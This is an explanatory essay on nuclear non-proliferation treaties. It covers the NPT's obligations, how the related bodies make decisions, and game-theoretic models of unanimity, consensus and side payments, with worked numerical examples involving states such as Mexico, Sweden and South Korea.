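# Unanimity, sovereignty and unequal stakes in nuclear non-proliferation agreements, and what they suggest for AI

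## The treaties, the bodies that run them, and the ways a state can refuse

Nuclear non-proliferation agreements are the treaties, inspection arrangements and export rules through which governments try to keep nuclear weapons from spreading to more states. The central one is the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970. It operates alongside an inspectorate in Vienna, a negotiating forum in Geneva, a group of exporting countries and, for enforcement, the UN Security Council. No world government stands behind these arrangements, so a treaty binds only the states that have accepted it. In some of these bodies, a single member can also block a decision. Advocates of international limits on advanced AI often cite the nuclear agreements as a precedent, so it matters how much of the nuclear record results from the need for each state's consent and how much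 from the power of a single member to block decisions.

### What the NPT asks of each side

The treaty divides its parties into two classes. Article IX defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 (*Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, UNODA). The five that qualify are the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. Every other party is a non-nuclear-weapon state and, because the date is fixed, can never become a nuclear-weapon state under the treaty.

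Article I bars the five nuclear-weapon states from transferring nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone, and from helping a non-nuclear-weapon state make or acquire them. Article II bars all other parties from receiving, making or acquiring nuclear weapons, and from seeking help to make them.

Article III adds inspection, but only for the non-nuclear-weapon states. Each of them must conclude an agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that puts all its peaceful nuclear material under safeguards, meaning the accounting and inspections by which the agency checks that none of it goes into weapons. The agreement must enter into force within eighteen months of the start of negotiations. Three parties, Equatorial Guinea, Guinea and Somalia, still have no such agreement, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026).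 Article III also bars all parties from selling nuclear material, or equipment designed to produce it, to a non-nuclear-weapon state unless safeguards cover the material.

In exchange, Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, so long as its use conforms with Articles I and II, and commits the parties to the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and knowledge. Article V promised non-nuclear states cheap access to peaceful nuclear explosions. Governments later dropped this 1960s idea for digging canals and harbours. Under Article VI, every party, not only the five nuclear-weapon states, undertakes to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the arms race and on nuclear disarmament. Karim Haggag, who directs the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), described the exchange in SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear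 weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) as a "grand bargain" in which the other states stay without nuclear forces if the nuclear-weapon states move towards disarmament.

One half of that bargain is much more precise than the other. A non-nuclear-weapon state promises to refrain from specific acts from the day it joins, and inspectors check that it does. Article VI has no deadline, no inspectors and no measure of success, so whether the five have kept it remains in dispute. Daryl Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association, a Washington advocacy group, argued shortly before the 2026 review conference that all five were in breach because no arms control talks were under way among them (*The NPT System Hangs in the Balance*, 2026). Read literally, the article requires negotiation but not disarmament, so a state that negotiated and failed would have complied. The International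 Court of Justice took a stricter view in its 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, which found a duty to bring the negotiations to a conclusion. Kimball's charge applies under either reading, because it is that there are no talks at all, but it is weaker against a state that offers talks and finds no partner.

### Who is in, who is out, and who has the weapons

Nearly every state belongs to the NPT. The usual count is 191 parties, but this includes North Korea, which announced its withdrawal in 2003 and whose legal status other parties still dispute. Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT) at a Glance* gives the count as "190 (191 with North Korea)". Iran remains a party. Its foreign ministry's spokesman has acknowledged a domestic debate about leaving but said that no decision to withdraw had reached the ministry, according to TASS's *Iran has yet to communicate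 its decision regarding NPT membership to MFA*.

India, Israel, Pakistan and South Sudan have never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They could join only as non-nuclear-weapon states, so India, Israel and Pakistan would have to disarm. South Sudan, which became independent in 2011 and has no nuclear programme, would have to give up almost nothing.

The treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states, but nine states are nuclear-armed, meaning they have the weapons whatever their legal position. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter of SIPRI's yearbook, estimate that the nine held 12,187 warheads in January 2026. Russia had about 5,420, the United States 5,042, China 620, France 370, Britain 225, India 190, Pakistan 170, Israel 90 and North Korea 60. The last four, which the treaty does not recognise as nuclear-weapon states, held about 510 warheads, or about 4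 per cent of the total.

About 9,745 of the world's 12,187 warheads are in military stockpiles for potential use, and the rest are retired and waiting for dismantlement. The total is still falling, but only because Russia and the United States are dismantling old warheads. The estimate for usable warheads rose by about 130 in a year, partly because SIPRI revised its count of Russia's. All these figures are somewhat uncertain, and more so since New START expired in February 2026 without a successor. It was the last treaty that limited the American and Russian arsenals, and it also required both governments to declare data about them.

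### The bodies and how they decide

The IAEA, founded in 1957, promotes civilian nuclear energy and carries out the safeguards that the NPT requires. Its Board of Governors judges whether a state has kept its safeguards agreement and can report a breach to the Security Council. The Board decides by vote, and a minority cannot block a decision. In June 2025 it found Iran in non-compliance although Russia and China voted against.

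The UN Security Council can authorise force and impose sanctions that bind every UN member. Its five permanent members, each of which can veto a resolution, are also the five states that the NPT recognises as nuclear-weapon states.

The Conference on Disarmament in Geneva is the standing forum for negotiating worldwide disarmament treaties. Its members need consensus even to adopt a programme of work, and they have not reached it in the current session, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies.

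The Nuclear Suppliers Group is an association of exporting governments, formed after India's first nuclear test in 1974. It is not based on a treaty. Its members agree on common guidelines for nuclear exports, and each applies them through its own law.

The NPT's parties normally hold a review conference every five years to assess how the treaty is working. Three annual preparatory meetings precede each conference. European Leadership Network's *Organisational matters relating to the postponed Tenth (2020) NPT Review Conference* (2021) points out that these meetings belong to the parties, who pay for them and set their rules. People often mistake them for UN meetings because many take place at UN headquarters.

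| Body | Members | Decision rule | Can one state block? |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA Board of Governors | 35 states | Majority of those voting; two-thirds for the budget and a few other matters | No |
| UN Security Council | 15 states, 5 of them permanent | On substance, nine votes in favour and no permanent member against | Only a permanent member |
| Conference on Disarmament | 65 states | Consensus, on procedure as well as substance | Yes, any member |
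| Nuclear Suppliers Group | 48 governments | Consensus | Yes, any member |
| NPT review conference | All parties to the treaty | Consensus in practice; the rules allow a two-thirds vote as a last resort | In practice, yes |

The blocking power in the last row comes from habit. VCDNP (2023), a research centre in Vienna, notes that the NPT itself has no guidelines for conducting reviews and that the parties adopt rules of procedure for each conference. Those rules allow for voting. The draft published by the United Nations gives the president the power to "ascertain consensus" and to "put questions to the vote", but the parties have preferred not to vote on matters of substance.

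The 1995 conference, which had to decide how long the treaty would last, partly explains why states might leave a majority vote unused. Article X let a simple majority of the parties decide for all of them, and just before the conference opened, observers counted a bare majority for making the treaty permanent. Yet according to the Acronym Institute, there was a shared understanding from the start that a bare majority would be legally sufficient but would fail politically, because a treaty with few means of verification depends largely on its credibility. The conference extended the treaty indefinitely without a vote.

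### Four powers under one name

Governments defend their freedom to refuse as a matter of sovereignty. The word covers at least four separate powers.

A state can decline to join at all. India, Israel and Pakistan did so, and the NPT's prohibitions have never applied to them.

A state that has joined a treaty can still decline a stronger obligation. The main nuclear case is the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement with the IAEA that gives inspectors more information and wider access, including to places a government has not declared. The agency drew it up in the 1990s, after inspectors found that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme while under ordinary safeguards. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies counts 144 states that have a protocol and another 12 that have signed but not ratified one. That leaves a few dozen parties under the older, weaker inspections.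 Because the protocol is voluntary, they remain in full legal standing.

A state can also leave the NPT under Article X, which ties this right to "national sovereignty". It must give three months' notice to the other parties and to the Security Council, with a statement of the "extraordinary events" that have put its supreme interests at risk. The state itself judges whether the events were extraordinary, and no court or committee has to agree. Only North Korea has ever announced a withdrawal from the treaty.

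Finally, a state can block a text that other states want to adopt. Unlike staying out, declining or leaving, which determine the refusing state's own obligations, blocking determines what the other states can agree to.

### Consent, unanimity, consensus and veto

State consent is the rule of international law that a treaty binds only the states that have accepted it. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the general code on the subject, applies this rule to all treaties. India's 1974 test of a nuclear device drew much condemnation, but it did not break the NPT, because India had never signed it.

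States can consent to a decision long before it is made. When they join the UN, they agree to carry out the Security Council's binding decisions. Resolution 1540 of 2004 could therefore require all of them, including the three nuclear-armed states that never joined the NPT, to keep nuclear weapons from terrorists and other private groups. The NPT's 1995 extension worked the same way. Each party had accepted on joining that a majority could make the treaty permanent, even if that party objected, though it kept the right to leave.

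Under a unanimity rule, a proposal fails unless every member votes for it. The NPT applies such a rule to some of its parties. Under Article VIII, an amendment needs the votes of a majority of the parties, including all five nuclear-weapon states and every party that sits on the IAEA's Board. An abstention by any of the nuclear-weapon states or Board members, some three dozen states at most, defeats the amendment. The article also preserves state consent, because an amendment that passes binds only the parties that ratify it.

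Consensus is a weaker requirement than unanimity because a text is adopted without a vote if no member formally objects. A state that dislikes a text can let it pass by staying silent, which a unanimity rule would not permit. But a formal objection blocks the text under either rule. On the last day of the 2026 review conference, the United States proposed adopting seven paragraphs on improving the review process as a separate decision. According to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), Japan spoke for the idea and Russia and China spoke against it. The president observed that there did not seem to be consensus, and the proposal lapsed without a vote.

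A veto belongs to a named state and stops a decision that others support. In April 2024, Japan and the United States proposed a Security Council resolution aimed at preventing a nuclear arms race in space. Thirteen of the fifteen members voted for it and China abstained, but it failed because Russia voted against it. Japan then held one of the ten temporary seats, so it could not have blocked a resolution by casting the only vote against it.

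The most harmful confusion among these terms is between state consent and unanimity. Under a consent rule, a treaty binds only the states that accept it, whereas a unanimity rule lets one state block the treaty for all the others. India has refused two nuclear treaties, with quite different results. The NPT took effect and bound its parties without India, and without France and China, which did not join until 1992. The 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which would outlaw all nuclear explosions, cannot enter into force until each of 44 listed states, including India, has ratified it. It has 178 ratifications but is still not in force because India and other listed states have not ratified it.

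The distinction between staying out of a treaty and blocking it is clearer in law than in politics. Pakistan long cited India's absence from the NPT as the reason for its own, so India's refusal had effects beyond India. But that refusal influenced Pakistan's choice without legally restricting it, and Pakistan was free to join at any time. The test-ban treaty, by contrast, cannot enter into force until all 44 required states ratify it, however many others are willing.

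## Why sovereign states keep the unanimity rule, and what it costs them

Governments wrote the 44-state condition into the test-ban treaty and chose consensus for the Conference on Disarmament and the Nuclear Suppliers Group. In each case they knowingly accepted the risk that one member might block all the others.

The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock set out the trade-off in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). A vote can leave a member worse off against its will, which they called an external cost, and reaching a decision takes time and bargaining, which they called a decision cost. A larger required majority makes a decision less likely to harm any given member. But as *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* (Miettinen and Vanberg, 2023) recounts the argument, it also brings more delay and sometimes gridlock. Under unanimity, no member has to accept a decision it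 opposes, so a proposal's supporters have to win over all the others.

### What one reluctant member costs the others

The political scientist Arild Underdal described the most direct of these drawbacks in *The Politics of International Fisheries Management* (1980). If states can act only when all the significant parties agree, and they judge a proposal purely on its merits, they will do no more than the least enthusiastic party accepts. He called this the law of the least ambitious program. For example, if nine states want inspectors to visit every nuclear plant monthly and a tenth will accept only one visit a year, all ten end up with one visit a year.

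A state that judges a proposal purely on its merits ignores payment and pressure, but Underdal accepted that either could move a reluctant state. *The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program*, by Hovi and Sprinz, reports that in 1998 he also narrowed the law to states that an agreement cannot do without. Even a superpower may not be essential. The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases took effect although the United States had rejected it. Similarly, the NPT could take effect without India, but the test-ban treaty cannot.

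Hovi and Sprinz also point out that unanimity can protect an ambitious measure if it is already in place and continues by default. If a failure to agree instead leaves each state to do as it likes, the least willing state gets its way. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, any permanent member of the Security Council could have vetoed sanctions. Once the Council had imposed them, any permanent member could keep them in place, because lifting them required a new resolution. Similarly, the NPT's amendment rule obstructs parties that want tougher obligations, and it would equally obstruct parties that wanted to loosen them.

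Reluctant states sometimes give way. In the 1980s, European Community talks on pollution from large combustion plants required a unanimous decision, and Britain was the least willing member. The other governments compensated Britain's allies until Britain was the only member still opposed, and it then gave way.

A state that can block a deal can also demand concessions in return for its consent, even if the deal would benefit it. In Hanken School of Economics' *New study reveals why unanimity rule causes conflict and delays*, Miettinen and Vanberg give the example of Turkey. Finland and Sweden needed every member's agreement to join NATO. After Turkey took a tough public position, the two countries agreed to lift arms embargoes and adopt counter-terrorism policies that Turkey had demanded, and the United States authorised a sale of F-16 fighter jets to Turkey. Outsiders can't easily tell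 whether a government in that position really objects or is bargaining, and Turkey may well have been doing both.

Miettinen and Vanberg model public threats of this kind among three or more players dividing a fixed gain. At the start of each round, every player can publicly vow to reject any share below a minimum they choose. Each vow then holds with a fixed probability, and fails if some event gives the player an excuse to back down. A randomly chosen player proposes a division, and all the players vote on it. If too few accept, another round begins, and the delay makes the gain worth a little less. Everyone knows which vows have held, so the delays do not come from players misjudging each other.

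Under unanimity, the model always has an equilibrium with wasteful delay. In an equilibrium, no player can gain by changing strategy alone. Adding players makes the delay worse, and an equilibrium without delay exists only if the players are few and their vows are likely to hold. When demands are moderate, someone has a reason to ask for more. Suppose all the players demand shares that add up to exactly the whole gain. If one player's vow then fails, that player will accept less, and another player who had demanded more could have taken the difference. So players raise their demands, and in any round where all the vows hold, the demands exceed what there is to divide and no deal passes.

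Miettinen and Vanberg found that even an all-but-one rule, which lets a proposal pass without one of the players, eliminates the delay, at least in equilibria where players do not base their behaviour on past rounds. A proposer can leave out whoever demands the most, so the players compete to be included.

This is a strong result, but it comes from a model in which immediate agreement is always best and an unfavourable decision harms nobody. When Hülya Eraslan and Antonio Merlo studied bargaining in which the gain varies over time, unanimity did better because a majority could settle too early for a poor deal. A more serious difficulty for arms control is that a player left out of the majority in the first model can do nothing about it, while a state that loses a vote still has its army and laboratories.

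### Why a state would obey a vote it lost

States often decide by consensus even where their rules let them vote. Hovi and Sprinz cite a database of international environmental agreements in which unanimity or consensus made up 47 per cent of the written decision rules and 79 per cent of those used in practice. NPT review conferences also decide by consensus, although their rules allow voting.

Maggi and Morelli (2003), in *Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations*, attribute this preference to the lack of any outside authority that could make an outvoted state comply. In their model, a group of countries faces a series of decisions about whether to act together. Each country receives a benefit B only if all of them act. Acting also has a cost for each country, which only that country knows. If the cost is low (less than B), the country gains from joint action, and if it is high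 (more than B), the country loses. The countries vote, and then each decides whether to act. Costs are drawn at random again for the next issue.

If a court could enforce the vote, the best rule would be to act whenever the supporters' gains exceeded the opponents' losses. The quota of supporters would then be (high cost − B) ÷ (high cost − low cost) of the members, which is usually some form of majority.

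Without a court, an outvoted country has to choose. By defecting it saves the high cost minus B, once. By complying it keeps the prospect of future cooperation. Maggi and Morelli assume that after any defection the countries never cooperate again, so an outvoted country complies only if

high cost − B ≤ [δ ÷ (1 − δ)] × U

U is a country's expected gain per period under the voting rule. The discount factor δ is the value today of one unit of benefit in the next period, so at δ = 0.9 a benefit next period is worth nine-tenths of the same benefit now. The term in square brackets adds up all the later periods.

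Unanimity does not have to satisfy this condition, because under it no country ever has to act at a loss. It therefore needs coordination but no enforcement, which is central to Maggi and Morelli's explanation. The best workable rule is the majority rule that a court would have enforced if countries value the future enough, and unanimity if they do not. A larger majority short of unanimity is never best, because raising the quota from two-thirds to nine-tenths does not reduce the loss of a country that is still outvoted.

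### A two-country example

Maggi and Morelli illustrate the value of acting against one's own interest with an example of two countries, where the benefit is 1 and the cost is either 0.5 or 1.2. The rest of this example is arithmetic on their figures, with the added assumptions that the two costs are equally likely, the countries' costs are independent, and a defection ends cooperation permanently. With only two countries, the alternative to unanimity is to act whenever at least one is in favour.

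| Costs (first country, second country) | Probability | Payoffs if one supporter is enough | Payoffs under unanimity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 | ¼ | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| 0.5, 1.2 | ¼ | 0.5, −0.2 | 0, 0 |
| 1.2, 0.5 | ¼ | −0.2, 0.5 | 0, 0 |
| 1.2, 1.2 | ¼ | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Average per period | | 0.2, 0.2 | 0.125, 0.125 |

Each country gains an average of 0.2 a period if one supporter is enough, compared with 0.125 if both must agree. But a country with a cost of 1.2 saves 0.2 by defecting, so it complies only if 0.2 ≤ [δ ÷ (1 − δ)] × 0.2, which requires a discount factor δ of at least 0.5.

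If the high cost rises to 1.4, acting when either country is in favour still gives a higher average payoff than unanimity, but that average falls to 0.15 while the saving from defection doubles to 0.4. The discount factor must now be at least 0.73 for the countries to keep to this rule. If it is between 0.5 and 0.73, they can do without unanimity when the high cost is 1.2 but need it when the high cost is 1.4.

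Maggi and Morelli use the discount factor to capture patience, the stability of governments and the frequency of decisions. A government that expects to lose office, or to wait years for the next decision, has less reason to protect future cooperation. This suggests that a conference that meets every five years is a poor place for binding majority votes.

Less intuitively, Maggi and Morelli find that similar preferences make majority rule easier to sustain, because countries that agree more often have more cooperation to lose. In the example with a high cost of 1.2, if the two countries have the same cost four times in five, the average gain when one supporter is enough rises from 0.2 to 0.23, and the required discount factor falls from 0.5 to 0.47.

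That finding depends heavily on the punishment. If the two countries respond to a defection by returning to unanimity, they still cooperate whenever both want to, and the defector loses only the extra benefit of majority rule. In the original example, with the high cost at 1.2, the required discount factor then rises from 0.5 to 0.73. If the countries agree four times in five, it rises to 0.87, because the two rules produce nearly the same results and a defector loses little. Under this milder punishment, then, similarity makes majority rule harder to sustain. Maggi and Morelli suggest expulsion, which would hurt the defector as much as ending all cooperation and be a more credible penalty. But a group can expel a member only if it can carry on without that member.

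Maggi and Morelli show that, for intermediate discount factors, it is best to require unanimity on high-stake issues and a majority on low-stake ones. In the two-country example, if the high cost is 1.4 for half the issues and 1.2 for the other half, this combination is best for discount factors between about 0.55 and 0.70. They compare it with the European Union, which decides most matters by majority but keeps unanimity for foreign policy, security policy and the admission of new members.

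The nuclear bodies only partly fit this pattern. The IAEA Board can find a state in breach by majority vote, even though few decisions could matter more to that state. But the vote does not oblige dissenting members to do anything burdensome. The Security Council decides on burdensome measures, such as binding sanctions, and its permanent members can veto them.

Side payments also lower the required discount factor. In the original example, it falls from 0.5 to one third if the country that wants to act pays 0.1 to the outvoted one. Maggi and Morelli find that payments can never remove the problem completely, because the paying country may refuse to pay once the other has acted, and a country that favours action may vote against it in the hope of compensation. Unanimity remains the best rule for countries that care little enough about the future.

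### A long future also makes bargaining harder

In all these calculations, states cooperate more easily when they value the future more. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, argued that valuing the future more makes an agreement easier to keep, but not easier to reach. States have to choose a treaty's terms before they can enforce it, and if they expect the treaty to last, they have more reason to bargain hard over those terms.

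His model has two stages. In the first, two states must choose between two deals. Both prefer either deal to none, but each favors a different one, so each waits for the other to concede while both suffer from having no agreement. Once one concedes, they enter the enforcement stage, in which each is tempted to cheat but fears retaliation. More deals are enforceable when states give future benefits more weight, detect cheating faster, and lose more from having no agreement.

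In the bargaining stage, a longer future raises the value of winning, since the winner enjoys the better terms for longer, and it lowers the cost of waiting. In the equilibria with delay, the expected time to agreement is

(x − y) ÷ (r × [1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)])

where x − y measures how far apart the two deals are, c₁ and c₂ are what each state loses per year without an agreement, and r is the annual discount rate. As r approaches zero, the expected delay grows without limit. Fearon gives an example in which the better deal is worth 20 per cent more than the worse one and states discount the future by 10 per cent a year. They agree within a year about 63 per cent of the time. If the discount rate is 5 per cent, the formula gives an average wait of two years instead of one, and the chance of agreement within a year drops to about 39 per cent.

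States that lose less from having no agreement can hold out longer, and Fearon treats this as a measure of their power on the issue. Usually neither side knows how much the other is losing, so holding out is also a way for a state to show that delay does it little harm. He also found that a shorter agreement should be easier to conclude. The NPT's initial term of 25 years fits this reasoning, but it does not show that the negotiators chose the term for that reason.

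The model's main weakness, as Fearon acknowledged, is that it allows only two deals. Real negotiators can split the difference, and standard models of that kind of bargaining predict immediate agreement if each side knows the other's position. With hidden information, the theory gives no single answer, and long delays remain possible. The prediction is therefore only that patient states will sometimes get stuck.

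Fearon's argument also implies that negotiators who expect a deal to be unenforceable have little reason to bargain hard over it, and may sign something vague for other political purposes. The NPT's disarmament article, which has no deadline and no inspectors, looks like a promise of this type, although disagreement between the superpowers and the other states could have produced the same wording. Many negotiations involve few disputes over cheating, but this is weak evidence that cheating does not matter, because governments may never have opened serious talks on the subjects where they feared it most.

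### When states know which side they will be on

Maggi and Morelli assume that when countries choose their voting rule, none of them knows whether it will favour or oppose the next proposal. A country that loses today therefore complies partly because it expects to win later. The assumption is a fair approximation for an organisation that sets industrial standards, where new and unrelated questions keep coming up.

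It does not describe the NPT, whose cut-off date permanently fixes the two classes of state. A government that borders a nuclear-armed rival also knows that it will face a higher cost from giving up its weapons option than a government without such a neighbour. Suppose one country in the two-country example always has a cost of 1.2 and the other always has a cost of 0.5. The first country loses 0.2 every time they act, and future cooperation would only add to its losses, so no discount factor will make it comply. The other country gains 0.5 each time and could afford to pay the first more than 0.2, but it would have to keep paying for as long as it wanted cooperation. Daniel Verdier's contract model of the NPT, in which states face different costs of compliance, fits this situation better.

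The assumption is partly true. In 1968 few governments could have said which of their neighbours would want a bomb thirty years later, and that uncertainty gave many of them a reason to want general rules.

Maggi and Morelli briefly considered unequal countries. They expected that a country with less to lose from an organisation's collapse would be harder to discipline, so the best workable rule might give a veto only to the powerful members. The Security Council has such a rule. The NPT's amendment procedure comes close, although it also gives a veto to the members of the IAEA Board.

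In *Optimal Voting Rules for International Organizations*, Caro-Burnett (2020) models unequal countries and finds that the best self-enforcing rule gives them different voting weights. Under some conditions, only a small group has voting power on each issue, which resembles the Security Council and its rotating seats. The resemblance is weak evidence about why the Council exists, because Caro-Burnett chose those conditions to match the UN's founding. The model also assumes that each country's position, for or against, is drawn at random again for every issue, and that even a country with no vote gains on average from belonging. Neither assumption fits a state that the same bargain harms year after year.

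Maggi and Morelli also predict that organisations that decide by unanimity will be smaller than those that decide by majority, and will move towards majority voting as they grow. Nuclear bodies do not fit this prediction well. The Conference on Disarmament and the NPT review conferences are both large, yet they still work by consensus. The model may still explain this if these bodies meet too rarely, or their members' interests conflict too much, for outvoted states to comply. But the record also fits a simpler explanation, that any member who benefits from a blocking power will use it to stop the others from taking it away.

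### Goods that need every state and goods that do not

So far we have assumed that joint action works only if every country takes part. Maggi and Morelli defend this assumption with the example of a customs union that raises its common external tariff. If one member keeps the old tariff, goods enter through that member and undo the increase for the whole union. An embargo on rare nuclear equipment has the same weakness, since a buyer needs only one willing seller.

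Many other goods grow with the number of participants but do not need everyone to take part. When Maggi and Morelli changed their model to allow for this, the best result without enforcement was a "coalition of the willing", in which the countries that want to act do so if there are enough of them to make it worthwhile, and the others stay out.

The difference greatly affects how much a hold-out can demand. Suppose there are ten countries, and acting costs each of them 0.5. If each gets a benefit of 1 only when all ten act, one refusal deprives each of the other nine of a net gain of 0.5, so together they would pay up to 4.5 to win over the tenth. Now suppose each participant instead gets a benefit of 0.1 for every country that acts. One refusal then reduces the benefit to each of the other nine from 1 to 0.9, so together they would pay at most 0.9. With only five participants, each would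 still cover its cost.

Coalitions can fail too, because countries may stay out if they receive the benefit anyway. Maggi and Morelli assume that countries outside the coalition receive little or none of the benefit. If outsiders receive all of it, a country in the ten-country example gains only 0.1 by joining and gives up 0.5. None of the ten would join voluntarily, even though all of them would be better off if all joined. Non-proliferation partly has this problem, because a state is safer when its neighbours have no nuclear weapons, whether or not it has made any promise itself. But suppliers can refuse nuclear technology to a state that rejects inspection.

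For goods that a coalition can supply without every state, the theory supports letting each state refuse to take part, since nobody can force a sovereign state to act at a loss, but not letting it block the others. The deadlocked Conference on Disarmament lets every member block the rest, whether or not they could usefully go ahead alone.

Whether a good requires every state's participation can also vary from state to state. Most non-nuclear-weapon states found the NPT worth joining without India, but Pakistan did not. In South Asia, therefore, the other states could not provide the treaty's intended benefits on their own.

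## What different states stood to lose, and what it took to make them join

How much a state loses by promising not to build nuclear weapons depends on its rivals, but the Non-Proliferation Treaty places the same duties on every non-nuclear-weapon state. Mexico and Pakistan could both have joined on those terms in 1968. Mexico, which had no hostile neighbour that had nuclear weapons or planned to build them, ratified the treaty in January 1969. Pakistan has never signed. It had fought a war with India in 1965, and India was refusing to sign.

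### What each kind of state gave up

The nuclear-weapon states gave up the least, mainly the freedom to give nuclear weapons to their allies. They kept their own arsenals and obtained a ban for nearly everyone else. *Durable institution under fire?*, an article on the treaty's prospects, says Washington and Moscow wanted that ban to keep their military lead, keep their influence over allies, and stay out of nuclear wars that weaker states might start.

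Allies of a superpower gave up more, but they had its protection as a substitute. The Carnegie Endowment (2010) described them as able to forgo a bomb if they were certain that their patron would protect them. They lost their insurance against desertion. A West German government without nuclear weapons had to trust that an American president would risk American cities to defend German ones. The NPT does not require a president to do so. The protection came from alliances, most of them older than the treaty.

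States with no armed rival, such as Mexico and Senegal, gave up little in practice by forgoing nuclear weapons, whether or not they had an ally to protect them. In return, they got easier access to fuel for research reactors and a promise from other non-nuclear-weapon states not to build nuclear weapons either.

A state with a dangerous rival gave up the most, but the treaty offered it nothing extra. No article obliges anyone to defend a member under threat. If the rival was already a nuclear-weapon state, as India's rival China was, the treaty also confirmed the rival's right to keep its weapons.

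### The treaty as a purchase

Verdier (2008), in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime*, models these differences by treating the nuclear powers as a single buyer that wants other states to sell their right to build nuclear weapons. He works out what the buyer must offer each state.

Every seller has one rival. The number z measures how intense the rivalry is, and so how much a state would gain from being the only one of the pair with nuclear weapons. Building them costs c. A state that arms alone gets z − c, and its unarmed rival gets −z. If both arm, the advantages cancel out and each gets −c. If neither arms, both get zero. When z is larger than c, the two states face a prisoner's dilemma, because each does better by arming whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither had.

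The buyer can pay a state an amount a for joining, impose a sanction d on a state that stays out, and impose a penalty s on a member that it catches cheating. Suppose the rival has joined and disarmed. A state that also joins gets a. A state that stays out and arms gets z − c, less the sanction d. It therefore joins if

a ≥ z − c − d

If the rival instead stays out and arms, a state gets a − z by joining and −c − d by staying out. Rearranging gives the same condition.

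Once inside, the state still has to prefer keeping its promise to arming in secret. Let q be the chance that a cheater escapes detection. The cheater gains z − c, collects the payment with probability q, and suffers the penalty with probability 1 − q. It keeps its promise only if

a ≥ (z − c) ÷ (1 − q) − s

The sanction on outsiders, d, does not appear here, because a secret cheater is still a member. A harsher sanction on outsiders brings in states that would rather have stayed out, and these members have the most reason to cheat. Verdier therefore finds that a buyer who sanctions outsiders more harshly must also punish cheating more severely.

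### One price or many

An example with illustrative figures shows why the nuclear powers did not simply make the treaty more generous. Suppose the building cost c is 3, the sanction d is 2, and there are ten states, each standing in for a pair of rivals, whose rivalry z runs from 1 to 10. A state then joins if its payment is at least z − 5.

| Rivalry z | Gain from arming alone | Payment needed to join | Cost if every member gets 3 | Cost if each gets only what it needs |
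|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | None | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| 4 and 5 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| 6 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 7 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 8 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 9 | 6 | 4 | Stays out | Stays out |
| 10 | 7 | 5 | Stays out | Stays out |
| Total | | | 24 | 6 |

States up to z = 5 join unpaid. A uniform payment large enough to bring in the state at z = 8 costs 24 in total, because all eight members receive it, including the five that would have joined without it. Payments tailored to each state bring in the same eight for 6. The remaining two states stay out and suffer the sanction.

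Whether to leave them out depends on how much the buyer values each state's renunciation. Suppose it values each at 3.5, and ignore the cost of imposing sanctions. If the buyer can tailor its payments, it will pay 1, 2 and 3 to the states at 6, 7 and 8, but not 4 to the state at 9, and the treaty will have eight members. If it must pay every member the same amount, it will pay nothing, because even the smallest useful payment, 1 to each of six members, costs 6 and gains only one state worth 3.5. The treaty will then have five members.

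Separate deals take time and diplomatic effort, so they make sense only for states that need them. In this example, three side deals are cheaper than a uniform payment as long as each costs less than 6 to negotiate. According to Verdier, this is why the treaty contains no security guarantee for all its members. Such a guarantee would have required the nuclear powers to protect dozens of states that were content to join without protection, so they offered guarantees separately to the states that would join only with one.

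The sums so far ignore cheating. If inspectors miss half of all cheaters and the penalty for those they catch is 4, the five unpaid members still keep their promises, though the one at z = 5 only just does so. The three paid members would take the money and cheat. To keep them honest, the buyer would have to pay them 2, 4 and 6, raising the total bill from 6 to 12. Alternatively, it could raise the penalty to 7. If inspectors missed nine cheaters in ten, it would take a penalty of 47 to keep the state at z = 8 honest. Poor inspection can make a reluctant state's membership almost worthless, though it matters little for states like Mexico.

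### Mexico, Sweden, South Korea and India

Verdier sorts actual states in the same way. He puts Mexico, Ecuador, Peru, Bolivia, Senegal and Morocco among those that would have joined for much less than the treaty offered. They were at peace with their neighbours and had no great nuclear ambitions.

Sweden also joined on the treaty's terms alone, but it was a closer decision. In 1963 its prime minister, Tage Erlander, told the United States that Sweden could build nuclear weapons "rather quickly and quite easily". He said there was no desire to do so, but that the decision would depend on whether West Germany acquired them. He hoped that an agreement among the great powers would spare his government the choice. The treaty's main benefit to Sweden was therefore West Germany's signature, and a reactor or a shipment of fuel would have been a poor substitute. This benefit is closer to a reduction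 in z than to the payment a.

The United States had to deal with South Korea and Taiwan individually. When South Korea arranged to buy a French plant for separating plutonium, which can fuel a bomb, the United States threatened to stop deliveries to an American reactor under construction there and promised to keep its military presence. South Korea dropped the purchase. The United States stopped a similar effort in Taiwan in 1975–76. Verdier uses these cases to illustrate what it took to make states renounce nuclear weapons, but Taiwan had ratified the NPT in 1970, and South Korea ratified it in April 1975, before the French deal collapsed. The dates suggest that American protection and pressure kept the two governments to a promise they had already made.

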